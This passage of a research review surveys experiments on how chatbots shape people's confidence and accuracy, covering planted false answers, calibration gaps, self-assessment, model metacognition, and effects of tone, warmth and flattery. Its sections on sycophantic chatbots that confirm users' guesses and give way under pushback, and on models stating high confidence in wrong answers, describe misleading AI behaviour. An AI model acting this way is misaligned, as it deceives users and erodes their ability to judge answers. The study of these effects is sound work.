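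The accuracy figures need the same adjustment because they count declined questions as not correct. Excluding those questions raises accuracy without AI from 28% to about 33%, while accuracy with AI stays at 10%. People without AI were still close to calibrated on average, and people with AI were still far too confident.

Participants without AI declined far fewer questions in Study 2 than in the other experiments, and the researchers suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged guessing. They dropped the confidence ratings from Studies 3 and 4, so the confidence result has not been repeated with these questions.

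#### What did money for accuracy change?

In Studies 2, 3 and 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. The results for people with AI were:

| | Declined: no money → money | Correct: no money → money | AI requests out of six: no money → money |
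|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | 5.4 → 4.9 |
| Study 3 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | 5.3 → 4.5 |
| Study 4 | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | Shown automatically |

Money led people to ask the AI a little less and to get more answers right. They also declined more questions in Studies 3 and 4, while the change in Study 2 could easily be due to chance. They still declined far fewer questions and got far fewer right than paid participants without AI, who declined 21% to 41% of the questions and got 27% to 33% right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would have a smaller effect on declining with AI than without it, but in all three experiments the effect was about the same size either way.

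Under these rules, declining pays only if an answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates most had no reason to decline. In Study 2, acting on that confidence would have cost the average participant with AI about 38 cents over six questions. The average participant without AI would have lost 7 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing. People without AI also guessed too often, declining only 21% of the questions despite an average confidence of 37.7.

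Marcoccia and colleagues argue that "sensible delegation to a reliable tool" can't explain why participants gave fewer "I don't know" answers, because the AI was almost always wrong. The argument doesn't quite follow, because participants didn't know the AI was wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to know a film's details has little reason to write "I don't know" after reading its reply. That expectation isn't foolish. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered correctly when the researchers gave them the six questions, although every model failed on one about a character's car. Error rates as high as those in the experiment are unusual, so the results show what happens when a chatbot invents an answer, but not how often it does so.

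### When a helpful assistant starts giving false answers

The AI in the film experiments was unreliable from the start. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant is accurate at first and then stops being accurate without warning.

Their 917 participants answered nine questions in three rounds, using YouTube videos about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. A typical question was what the thieves had dropped at the Louvre. Some people had only the videos. Others also had an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could process the videos, and they were free to use either source. For some of this second group, the researchers instructed the assistant to give false but plausible answers in the third round. Its accuracy for these participants was between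 90% and 97% in the first two rounds and about 10% or less in the third.

The researchers recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. In the third round, people with the false assistant skipped that part for 45% of questions on short videos and 60% on long ones. Their accuracy on those questions was around 20%, about 30 points lower than among people without AI who also skipped it. When they had watched it, their accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower than without AI.

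People chose what to watch, so those who watched may also have been more careful in other ways. A fairer comparison includes everyone. On long videos, the published figures imply that people with the false assistant got a little under 45% right overall, compared with about 75% for people without AI.

People rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the average was around 4.5 whether they had the helpful assistant, the false one or no assistant. Confidence was slightly lower when they had skipped the relevant part of the video, with or without AI. Even without AI, people who had skipped that part gave ratings close to the maximum, though they were right only about half the time.

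#### Did anyone notice the change?

A minority of participants probably became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of questions when it was giving false answers, compared with 7.9% when it was still helpful. With long videos, the increase was from 9.9% to 13.8%. The false answers also removed the time savings on short videos, which suggests some people stopped to check.

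Most people did not check the assistant's answers, a habit that had been forming since the first round. People whose assistant stayed helpful throughout used only the assistant to answer 37% of questions on long videos in the first round and 59% in the third. Møller and colleagues stress that their result reflects trust built up through earlier good answers, and that it may not apply to an assistant that misleads people from the beginning. Relying on the assistant had worked well for participants until it began misleading them, since its answers had almost always been right and asking it was faster than searching a video.

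### Why did confidence rise in two experiments and not in the third?

The difference probably comes from how confident people were without AI. The table uses the first reasoning experiment and the film experiment with confidence ratings and no money. For accuracy in the video study, it uses the long videos.

| | Film details | Reasoning problems | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 28% | 46% | About 75% |
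| Confidence without AI | 29.6 out of 100 | 65.3 out of 100 | About 4.5 out of 5 |
| Confidence with AI | 75.9 out of 100 | 77.0 out of 100 | About 4.5 out of 5 |

People using AI were almost equally confident about film details and reasoning problems, but people working alone were far less confident about the film details than about the reasoning problems. Few people remember a minor character's hairstyle, so those without AI knew they were guessing. On the reasoning problems, most people felt fairly sure of their own answer, even when it was the tempting wrong one. In the video study, people could look the answer up, and their confidence without AI was already so near the top of the scale that AI could hardly raise it.

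Results within the video study also suggest that AI raises confidence mainly when people would otherwise feel unsure. Long videos made people less confident, presumably because details were harder to find, but an assistant offset this loss, even in the round when its answers were false.

In the video study, confidence was no higher with the helpful assistant than without one, so the planted errors don't explain why it stayed flat. The study's five-point scale may be part of the reason, because it left little room to express a small change. Participants in the other two studies could choose any number from 0 to 100. The timing also differed, with the first reasoning experiment asking for one overall rating at the end and the other two studies asking after every answer.

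These explanations remain uncertain because they come from comparing different tasks and people. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and confidence scale, and vary only whether they can look up the answer without AI.

The film experiments can't show whether confidence falls when the AI is wrong, because their AI was almost never right. The third reasoning experiment and the last round of the video study both compared right and wrong AI answers, and average confidence didn't fall noticeably in either when the AI was wrong.

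## Can people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones?

People tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, at least when the subject is unfamiliar and they can't look anything up. They also overestimate how well they do with an AI's help, though probably no more than when they work alone.

In the experiments with planted errors, participants' average confidence hardly fell when the AI was wrong. Measuring how well a person can tell correct answers from incorrect ones requires that person's confidence ratings for many answers of both kinds.

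### How well do readers judge single answers?

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to each read 40 AI answers and estimate the probability that each one was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini had answered short trivia questions.

Participants rated the AI's answer, not their own. On the multiple-choice questions they then chose their own answer, but nobody asked how sure they were of it. The experiment therefore can't show how confident people would have been in work they copied from the AI.

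The researchers compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Before answering a multiple-choice question, it might assign 46% to the letter C and divide the rest among A, B and D. It then answers C, and its confidence is 46%. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers. In the paper's illustration, someone is 95% sure that C is correct after reading the model's explanation.

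Steyvers and colleagues describe two differences between readers and models. The *calibration gap* is how much worse people's confidence matches the accuracy of the answers than the model's own confidence does, measured by ECE. The *discrimination gap* is how much worse people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default:

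| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-3.5, a typical participant would favour the right one about 59% of the time. Choosing by the model's own confidence scores would pick the right one about 75% of the time. Participants were also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5's answers, mostly because they gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong.

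People who thought they knew a subject were hardly any better at telling GPT-3.5's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Those who expected to answer more than half of a topic's questions correctly had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and there was no real evidence of a difference.

Two features of the design may have widened the gap. First, the questions were spread fairly evenly across the model's range of confidence. In everyday use a model is confident about most questions, so its confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Second, the researchers selected the model's answer before asking it to explain that answer. A model told to explain C will probably give reasons for C even if its confidence in C is only 46%. If it works through the problem before answering, its explanation may express more doubt.

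Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations conveyed more confidence than the models' numbers indicated. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also produce whatever text best fits it, much as people find extra reasons for a choice after making it. The experiment did not test either idea.

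### What did length and wording change?

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The third length was a single sentence that gave no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

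Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single-sentence ones. The researchers estimated that the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on people's ability to tell the answers apart as if it had one. Length is one of several features that can raise confidence without improving that ability.

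With all three models, the wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure". But the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, because each question appeared about equally often with each wording. "I am sure" could introduce an answer to which the model gave a probability of 30%. That probably explains why the AUCs were even lower than in the first experiment.

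Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. The matching phrase was "not sure" when confidence fell below a lower threshold, "sure" when it was above an upper one, and "somewhat sure" in between. They kept only the ratings for which a participant had happened to see the matching phrase, which should be about a third of all ratings. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models. The evidence for better discrimination was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and weaker for PaLM 2.

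This was a simulation, since no participant saw matched wording throughout. People who did might learn that the phrases were informative and rely on them more, or they might stop noticing them after the first dozen answers. The result still shows that part of the discrimination gap comes from how models write, because the same readers judged better when the wording was informative.

### Why didn't better judgement lead to better answers?

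With matched wording, participants were better at recognising doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones, so they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately.

Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI's answer would have been right in 39%. The AI was right about half the time overall, so participants had some sense of which answers to doubt, but their replacements were slightly less accurate. Across all questions, they got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which got 52% by itself, and 45% with PaLM 2, which got 47%.

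Suppose the AI chooses B out of four options and is 40% confident in it. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should still choose B. Learning that the AI is unsure should lower that person's confidence, but it is no reason to change the answer.

The task also gave participants little chance to act on their doubts. They could not leave a question blank, and the researchers told them to work from their own knowledge and the AI's response. Getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones could still help people at home, who are free to check the answers they doubt.

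### Do people know how well they have done overall?

People who use AI for a set of problems tend to overestimate how many they got right. The main evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), in which people worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. In a typical problem, the test-taker reads a short argument and picks which of five statements it implies.

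ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved. These ratings measure participants' confidence in their own answers, unlike those of Steyvers and colleagues.

All 246 participants in the first study used AI. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues (2021). The average score in that earlier group was 9.45. The second study had 452 participants, including a new group without AI. Participants could earn a bonus by accurately estimating their own scores.

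| | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

AI raised people's scores by about three and a half points. It raised their estimates of their own scores by about the same amount, so they overestimated themselves by nearly four points with or without AI.

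Others have presented the research differently. Aalto University, the lead researchers' university, attributed the overestimation to AI in the title of its announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of work on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) writes that the gap between real and estimated performance widens with AI. Study 1 partly supports this, because its participants overestimated themselves more than Jansen and colleagues' sample did. But that sample came from a different study with no bonus and no AI.

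Study 2 offers a fairer comparison, and the gap did not widen there. But the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the people who rushed were also the most overconfident, excluding them made the group without AI look better calibrated than it was.

Overestimating one's score by the same amount can still matter more with AI. In Study 2, participants with AI expected about three errors in 20 answers and made almost seven, while those without it expected about six and made ten. Someone who expects three errors has less reason to check their answers than someone who expects six.

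#### Where did the overestimate come from?

Much of the overestimate seems to have come from people's expectations of ChatGPT. Before starting, participants in Study 1 predicted that they would solve 15.96 of the 20 problems with its help. Afterwards, still not knowing which answers were right, they estimated that they had solved 16.50.

They also thought ChatGPT would have solved about 17.7 of the 20 problems alone, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The 17.7 is imprecise because the estimates vary so widely that some people must have entered numbers above 20. However, two of the four score groups show no sign of such entries, and their averages were 17.7 and 18.0. People who copy most answers from an AI and think it gets 18 out of 20 will expect a high score.

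Many participants mostly copied. In Study 1, 145 of the 246 described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers. About three-quarters of the nearly 12,000 messages were exact or near copies of a problem, though the interface had a button that made this easy.

In both studies, people who used ChatGPT scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT alone. People without AI solved almost half of the problems, so participants presumably had some knowledge to contribute. If they had recognised ChatGPT's mistakes and corrected even a few, they would have scored higher than it did.

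In Study 2, people with AI gave an average confidence of 86 out of 100 to their correct answers and 83 to their incorrect ones. Their average AUC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.62, compared with 0.61 for people without AI. AI therefore made little difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In Study 1, the average AUC was also 0.62, and 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance.

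The slider ratings also differ from the estimates at the end in how much overconfidence they show. Read as percentages, the ratings imply that people in Study 2 were overconfident by about 18 points with AI and 27 without it. A slider from "unsure" to "certain" doesn't really measure probability, but the lower figure with AI is another reason to doubt that AI made people more overconfident on these problems.

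#### The usual link between skill and self-assessment

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their score more than people who do well, and the best performers sometimes underestimate theirs. Psychologists call this the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, although some argue that it is partly a statistical artefact. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people used AI.

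They reached this conclusion with a model of how skill relates to actual and estimated scores:

Actual share correct = Φ(θ)

Estimated share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

θ is a person's skill, and Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias b raises everyone's estimate, and the noise σ measures how loosely estimates follow skill. If σ is 1, the bias raises every estimate by the same amount on the skill scale. If σ is larger, estimates bunch together, so weak performers overestimate themselves more and strong performers less.

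In Study 1, σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for people with AI, while b was 0.23 and 0.45. Putting these values into the formulas gives the following estimates for a weak and a strong performer:

| Actual score | Estimated score without AI | Estimated score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 out of 20 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 17 out of 20 | 15.2 | 18.6 |

The effect disappeared here because strong performers became overconfident too. Weak performers did not become better judges of themselves. The change was smaller in Study 2, where the same calculation shows the weak performer's overestimate falling from 5.2 to 4.7 points with AI and the strong performer's rising from 0.6 to 1.6.

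The reported disappearance also depends on the model. In the raw data from Study 1, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its score by 4.5 points, and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues attribute that difference to the general bias and to the maximum score of 20, since someone who scores 16 can't overestimate by more than four points.

A score achieved with AI is also a poor measure of a person's skill. Anyone who pasted every problem into ChatGPT would score about 14, whatever their ability. Scores varied less with AI than without it, and some of the remaining variation came from chance differences in ChatGPT's answers. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that AI may have left people equally skilled but still unaware of how they had done.

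#### Did knowing about AI help?

Participants with AI who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, but they did not solve more problems. The ratings came from a questionnaire that also covered participants' ability to appraise AI critically and their practical use of it.

In Study 2, people with more technical understanding were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.21 between technical understanding and AUC. In Study 1 the correlation was −0.10, which could be due to chance.

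These relationships are all weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. People also rated themselves on the questionnaire, so those who tend to think well of their abilities would report both a high understanding of AI and a high score. The result gives reason to doubt that familiarity with AI protects people from overconfidence, but it does not show that learning about AI makes them worse judges.

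### How well do models judge their own answers?

A chatbot can warn users about a wrong answer only if the model has some sign that the answer may be wrong. A user who knows nothing about the subject and relies entirely on the model's confidence can't have a higher AUC than the model. Newer models are more accurate than those Steyvers and colleagues used, but not all of them are better at distinguishing their own right answers from their wrong ones.

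Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two newer models to answer questions and then state the probability that each answer was correct. The AUCs were:

| | Trivia | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Kale's trivia questions came from the same collection that Steyvers and colleagues used. GPT-5.4's AUC of 0.61 is close to the 0.59 people achieved by reading GPT-4o mini's explanations, and well below the 0.78 of GPT-4o mini's internal confidence. The comparison is rough because Steyvers and colleagues selected their questions and read the model's probabilities directly, whereas Kale drew questions at random and asked the models to state their confidence as a number. Still, users could see a model's stated confidence, unlike its internal probabilities.

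Results vary widely between models and tasks. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), AUCs on medical questions ranged from 0.64 for GPT-5 nano to 0.92 for GPT-5, and the small, older GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.87. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the 108 questions, so the test could not measure how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. As models improve, researchers will need harder or longer tests to measure this ability.

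A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank its chances usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. The AUC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and forecasting success before an attempt is a different task from judging a finished answer.

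ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, almost the same as the volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that anyone could expect by guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. One volunteer is a thin basis for comparing models with people.

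#### Wrong answers with high confidence

Current models state high confidence in many of their wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs and found that they stated at least 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so its ratings were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

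John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, found something similar with 60 problems in Indian contract law. Each assistant gave a verdict and rated its confidence from 1 to 10:

| Assistant | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong verdicts rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave a confidence rating of 9 or 10 to every verdict it got wrong. John and colleagues acknowledge that telling the assistants to act as senior judges and give a definite verdict may have raised their ratings.

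The paper can't show whether law students know when legal AI is wrong, although its subtitle also raises that question. The 380 students answered a survey about their habits and never judged an AI answer. Those who had come across several invented court cases reported checking AI citations more often (4.2 on a five-point scale) than those who had come across none (2.8). But students who check more will also discover more invented cases, so the survey can't show whether the checking or the encounters came first.

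#### What an imperfect warning would cost

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed earlier measurements and found that models' AUCs on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of every 100 questions right and withholds the answers it is least sure of. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to withhold 39 of the 75 right answers at an AUC of 0.71, and about 21 at an AUC of 0.85. The loss becomes small only at an AUC of 0.95 or more.

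A user who checked every answer with a warning would face much the same trade-off, which limits how much effort even a perfectly honest warning could save.

Training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, but perhaps not for the errors that matter most. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The trained models' confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training material, but on less familiar topics it mostly followed consistency, or how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others.

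When a model gives different answers to the same question, at least some of them must be wrong, so inconsistency is a reasonable sign of error. Checking for consistency does not catch wrong answers that a model reliably repeats. The trained models were often highly confident in those errors, so a user who asked them "are you sure?" would have been falsely reassured. These were small models that answered without working through the problem first, and larger ones may do better.

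## What in an answer raises confidence without raising accuracy?

Explanations, fluent prose, a conversational tone and stated certainty can all raise confidence in an AI's answer, or trust in the AI, without making people more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found this effect for long answers and confident wording. The evidence on warmth and flattery is more mixed. A clear test would vary one feature, keep the facts the same, and measure both confidence and accuracy, but most experiments don't do all of these.

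### Explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing one after the other. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or, for answers from another model, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced that model. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

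| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy by about 13 points and hardly changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence by 0.2 points (p = 0.010) but did not improve their accuracy. It also didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation.

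The rise in confidence is small, and some of it may come from repetition. Everyone saw an explanation at the third stage, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have risen if people had answered a third time without one.

Explanations can also make people much more accurate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 80 students each answered ten questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI's 60%. They accepted more of its right answers (89% compared with 63%) and replaced more of its wrong answers with right ones (48% compared with 28%).

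Explanations may have helped on these questions because a reader can compare a written argument with the passage it is about. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, although the two experiments also used different models. The law school experiment measured trust and understanding but not confidence in each answer, so it can't show whether the students' confidence rose in line with their accuracy.

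### Fluency and a conversational tone

Fluent language may offset a chatbot's mistakes when users rate it. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises research in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Eloquence may have compensated for the errors, but users would also have rated the two systems equally if they had noticed neither the errors nor the style. Comparing the eloquent system with a curt one that made the same mistakes would distinguish between these explanations.

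People were more likely to find false health information credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style, according to an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. McVerry (2026) describes the study for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false reply, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

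Because every reply was false, any increase in credibility made people's beliefs less accurate. But the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling true replies from false ones, since that tone might raise belief in true replies just as much.

Liao and Sundar use the term "negative machine heuristic" for the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. In their explanation, a conversational reply weakens this belief, which makes people less wary. Sundar adds that a chatbot's replies seem tailored because they address the user's particular question.

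The researchers also tested a tool that let people check whether evidence supported the reply. One version only showed a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Another had a button that people had to click before continuing, and a third had a button they could ignore. Some participants had no tool. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. People who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

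Nearly half of the participants checked the reply when they had the option. Those who did may already have been suspicious, so the button that everyone had to click is a fairer test. Because there were no true replies to check, we can't tell from the study whether the tool improves calibration or just makes people doubt everything.

### Warmth

*The Decision to Verify* tested a friendly style while keeping the facts the same. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on half of them, and they could also search the web. The researchers generated neutral answers, then had a model rewrite them with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The published estimates imply that the friendly style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.030).

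Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer, though that result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because this effect is about the same size as the one for wrong answers, warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than less discerning.

The chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on users' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so users who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no clear effect on whether users checked other sources.

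Participants rated their confidence after each question, but the researchers used these ratings to help predict accuracy and agreement, not to test whether warmth raised confidence. If a friendly tone makes people surer and that changes their answers, holding confidence constant also hides this part of warmth's effect. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, a modest difference.

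### Stated certainty

When an AI gives a confidence level with its answers, people's confidence in their own judgement can move towards that level. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people an income-prediction task like the one Ma and colleagues used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was a conventional prediction program, not a chatbot, and it showed its confidence in each prediction as a percentage. Its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, and 80% of its predictions were correct.

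In the second round, participants gave their own prediction and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's, so the AI could influence these first answers only through what they had seen on earlier questions. Their average confidence still moved closer to 80.4%, and in the third round, without the AI, it remained closer than at the start. Their own accuracy stayed at about 64%.

Moving towards the AI's confidence made most people's calibration worse. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants had an average confidence above their own accuracy but below the AI's confidence, so moving closer to the AI made them more overconfident. In the first round, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared in the later rounds.

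The AI's 80% was a good estimate of its own accuracy but not of the participants'. Adopting the AI's confidence makes more sense when people also adopt its answer. Some participants could revise their prediction after seeing the AI's, and their average confidence in these final answers differed from the AI's by about 3 points, compared with 8 for their first answers. Someone who copies a prediction from a program that is right 80% of the time has good reason to be about 80% confident in it, but they risk being overconfident if the AI's stated confidence is too high.

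Li and colleagues think people imitated the AI, much as members of a group come to express similar confidence. But every participant saw the same AI, and there was no comparison group without one, so people may have become more confident through practice. The researchers point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less so, but unusually high ratings tend to fall anyway when people are measured again. A better test would give one group an AI that is 60% confident and another group an AI that is 90% confident. Telling people after each question whether they were right reduced the shift in confidence, probably because it gave them better evidence about their own accuracy.

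### Flattery

Flattery can raise users' confidence by confirming what they already believe. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them even when criticism would be more useful. It can mislead users even when the chatbot says nothing false.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. The user suspects that each number must be two more than the last, but the real rule is that the numbers must increase. The chatbot offers the example 6, 8, 10, which fits both rules.

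If the user thinks the two rules are equally likely, and only one in ten rising sets goes up in twos, a randomly chosen example that goes up in twos is ten times as likely under the user's rule as under the real one. It should raise the user's confidence from 50% to 91%, and a second should raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot picked the examples to match the user's guess, it would have offered them under either rule, so they are no evidence and confidence should stay at 50%. A user who doesn't know how the chatbot chose its examples can reason correctly and still become almost certain of the wrong rule.

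*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) sets out this argument mathematically and tests it with people who had to discover a rule about numbers. A chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in what they believed, and an unmodified chatbot had much the same effect. People who instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, including ones that went against their expectations, found it more often than those given agreeable examples.

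Flattery also affects judgements that have no single right answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people that compared chatbots that endorsed the user's side of a personal conflict with chatbots that did not. Research on such conflicts found that flattery made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship, according to a summary in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026).

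Naveed and Fain did not find a similar rise in their experiment. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and with three different sets. The "objective" set put accuracy before agreement, and the other two called for mild or strong flattery. In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version of the chatbot.

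| Version | Correct after repeated pushback (automated test) | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 9.7% |

People's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the size of the change did not differ clearly between versions (p = 0.298). The objective version lowered confidence more often than the standard one, but the overall difference between versions on this point was not quite significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056).

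The standard version was probably too flattering to be a neutral comparison, because it agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of test questions, where 50% would be neutral. This experiment and the one on hidden rules therefore suggest that deliberately flattering instructions add little to the effect of an ordinary chatbot. Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so the discussions don't show whether anyone's extra confidence was misplaced.

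### Is ease of reading taken as a sign of truth?

Several of these effects may occur because people treat easy-to-read statements as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. It can be a useful cue to truth, because people often find a statement easier to take in when it fits what they already know. But a language model can write a false statement as smoothly as a true one, so the cue no longer helps. Readers may also think they understand a subject because the text about it is easy to read.

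None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. A direct test would give readers an easier and a harder version of the same answers, check that they found one harder to read, and compare their confidence in true and false answers. The Radboud research comes closest because it concerns fluent language, but its fluent and curt systems also differed in accuracy. The health experiment varied how conversational a reply was, and Liao and Sundar explain its result by people's beliefs about machines. The warm answers in *The Decision to Verify* added emojis and friendly phrases, which do not obviously make a fact easier to read.

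Ease of reading doesn't explain some results well. A long explanation takes more effort to read than a single sentence, yet Steyvers and colleagues' participants were more confident after reading the long ones. "I am sure" is also no easier to read than "I am not sure". People may take length and certainty as signs that the writer knows the subject, as they might with a human expert.

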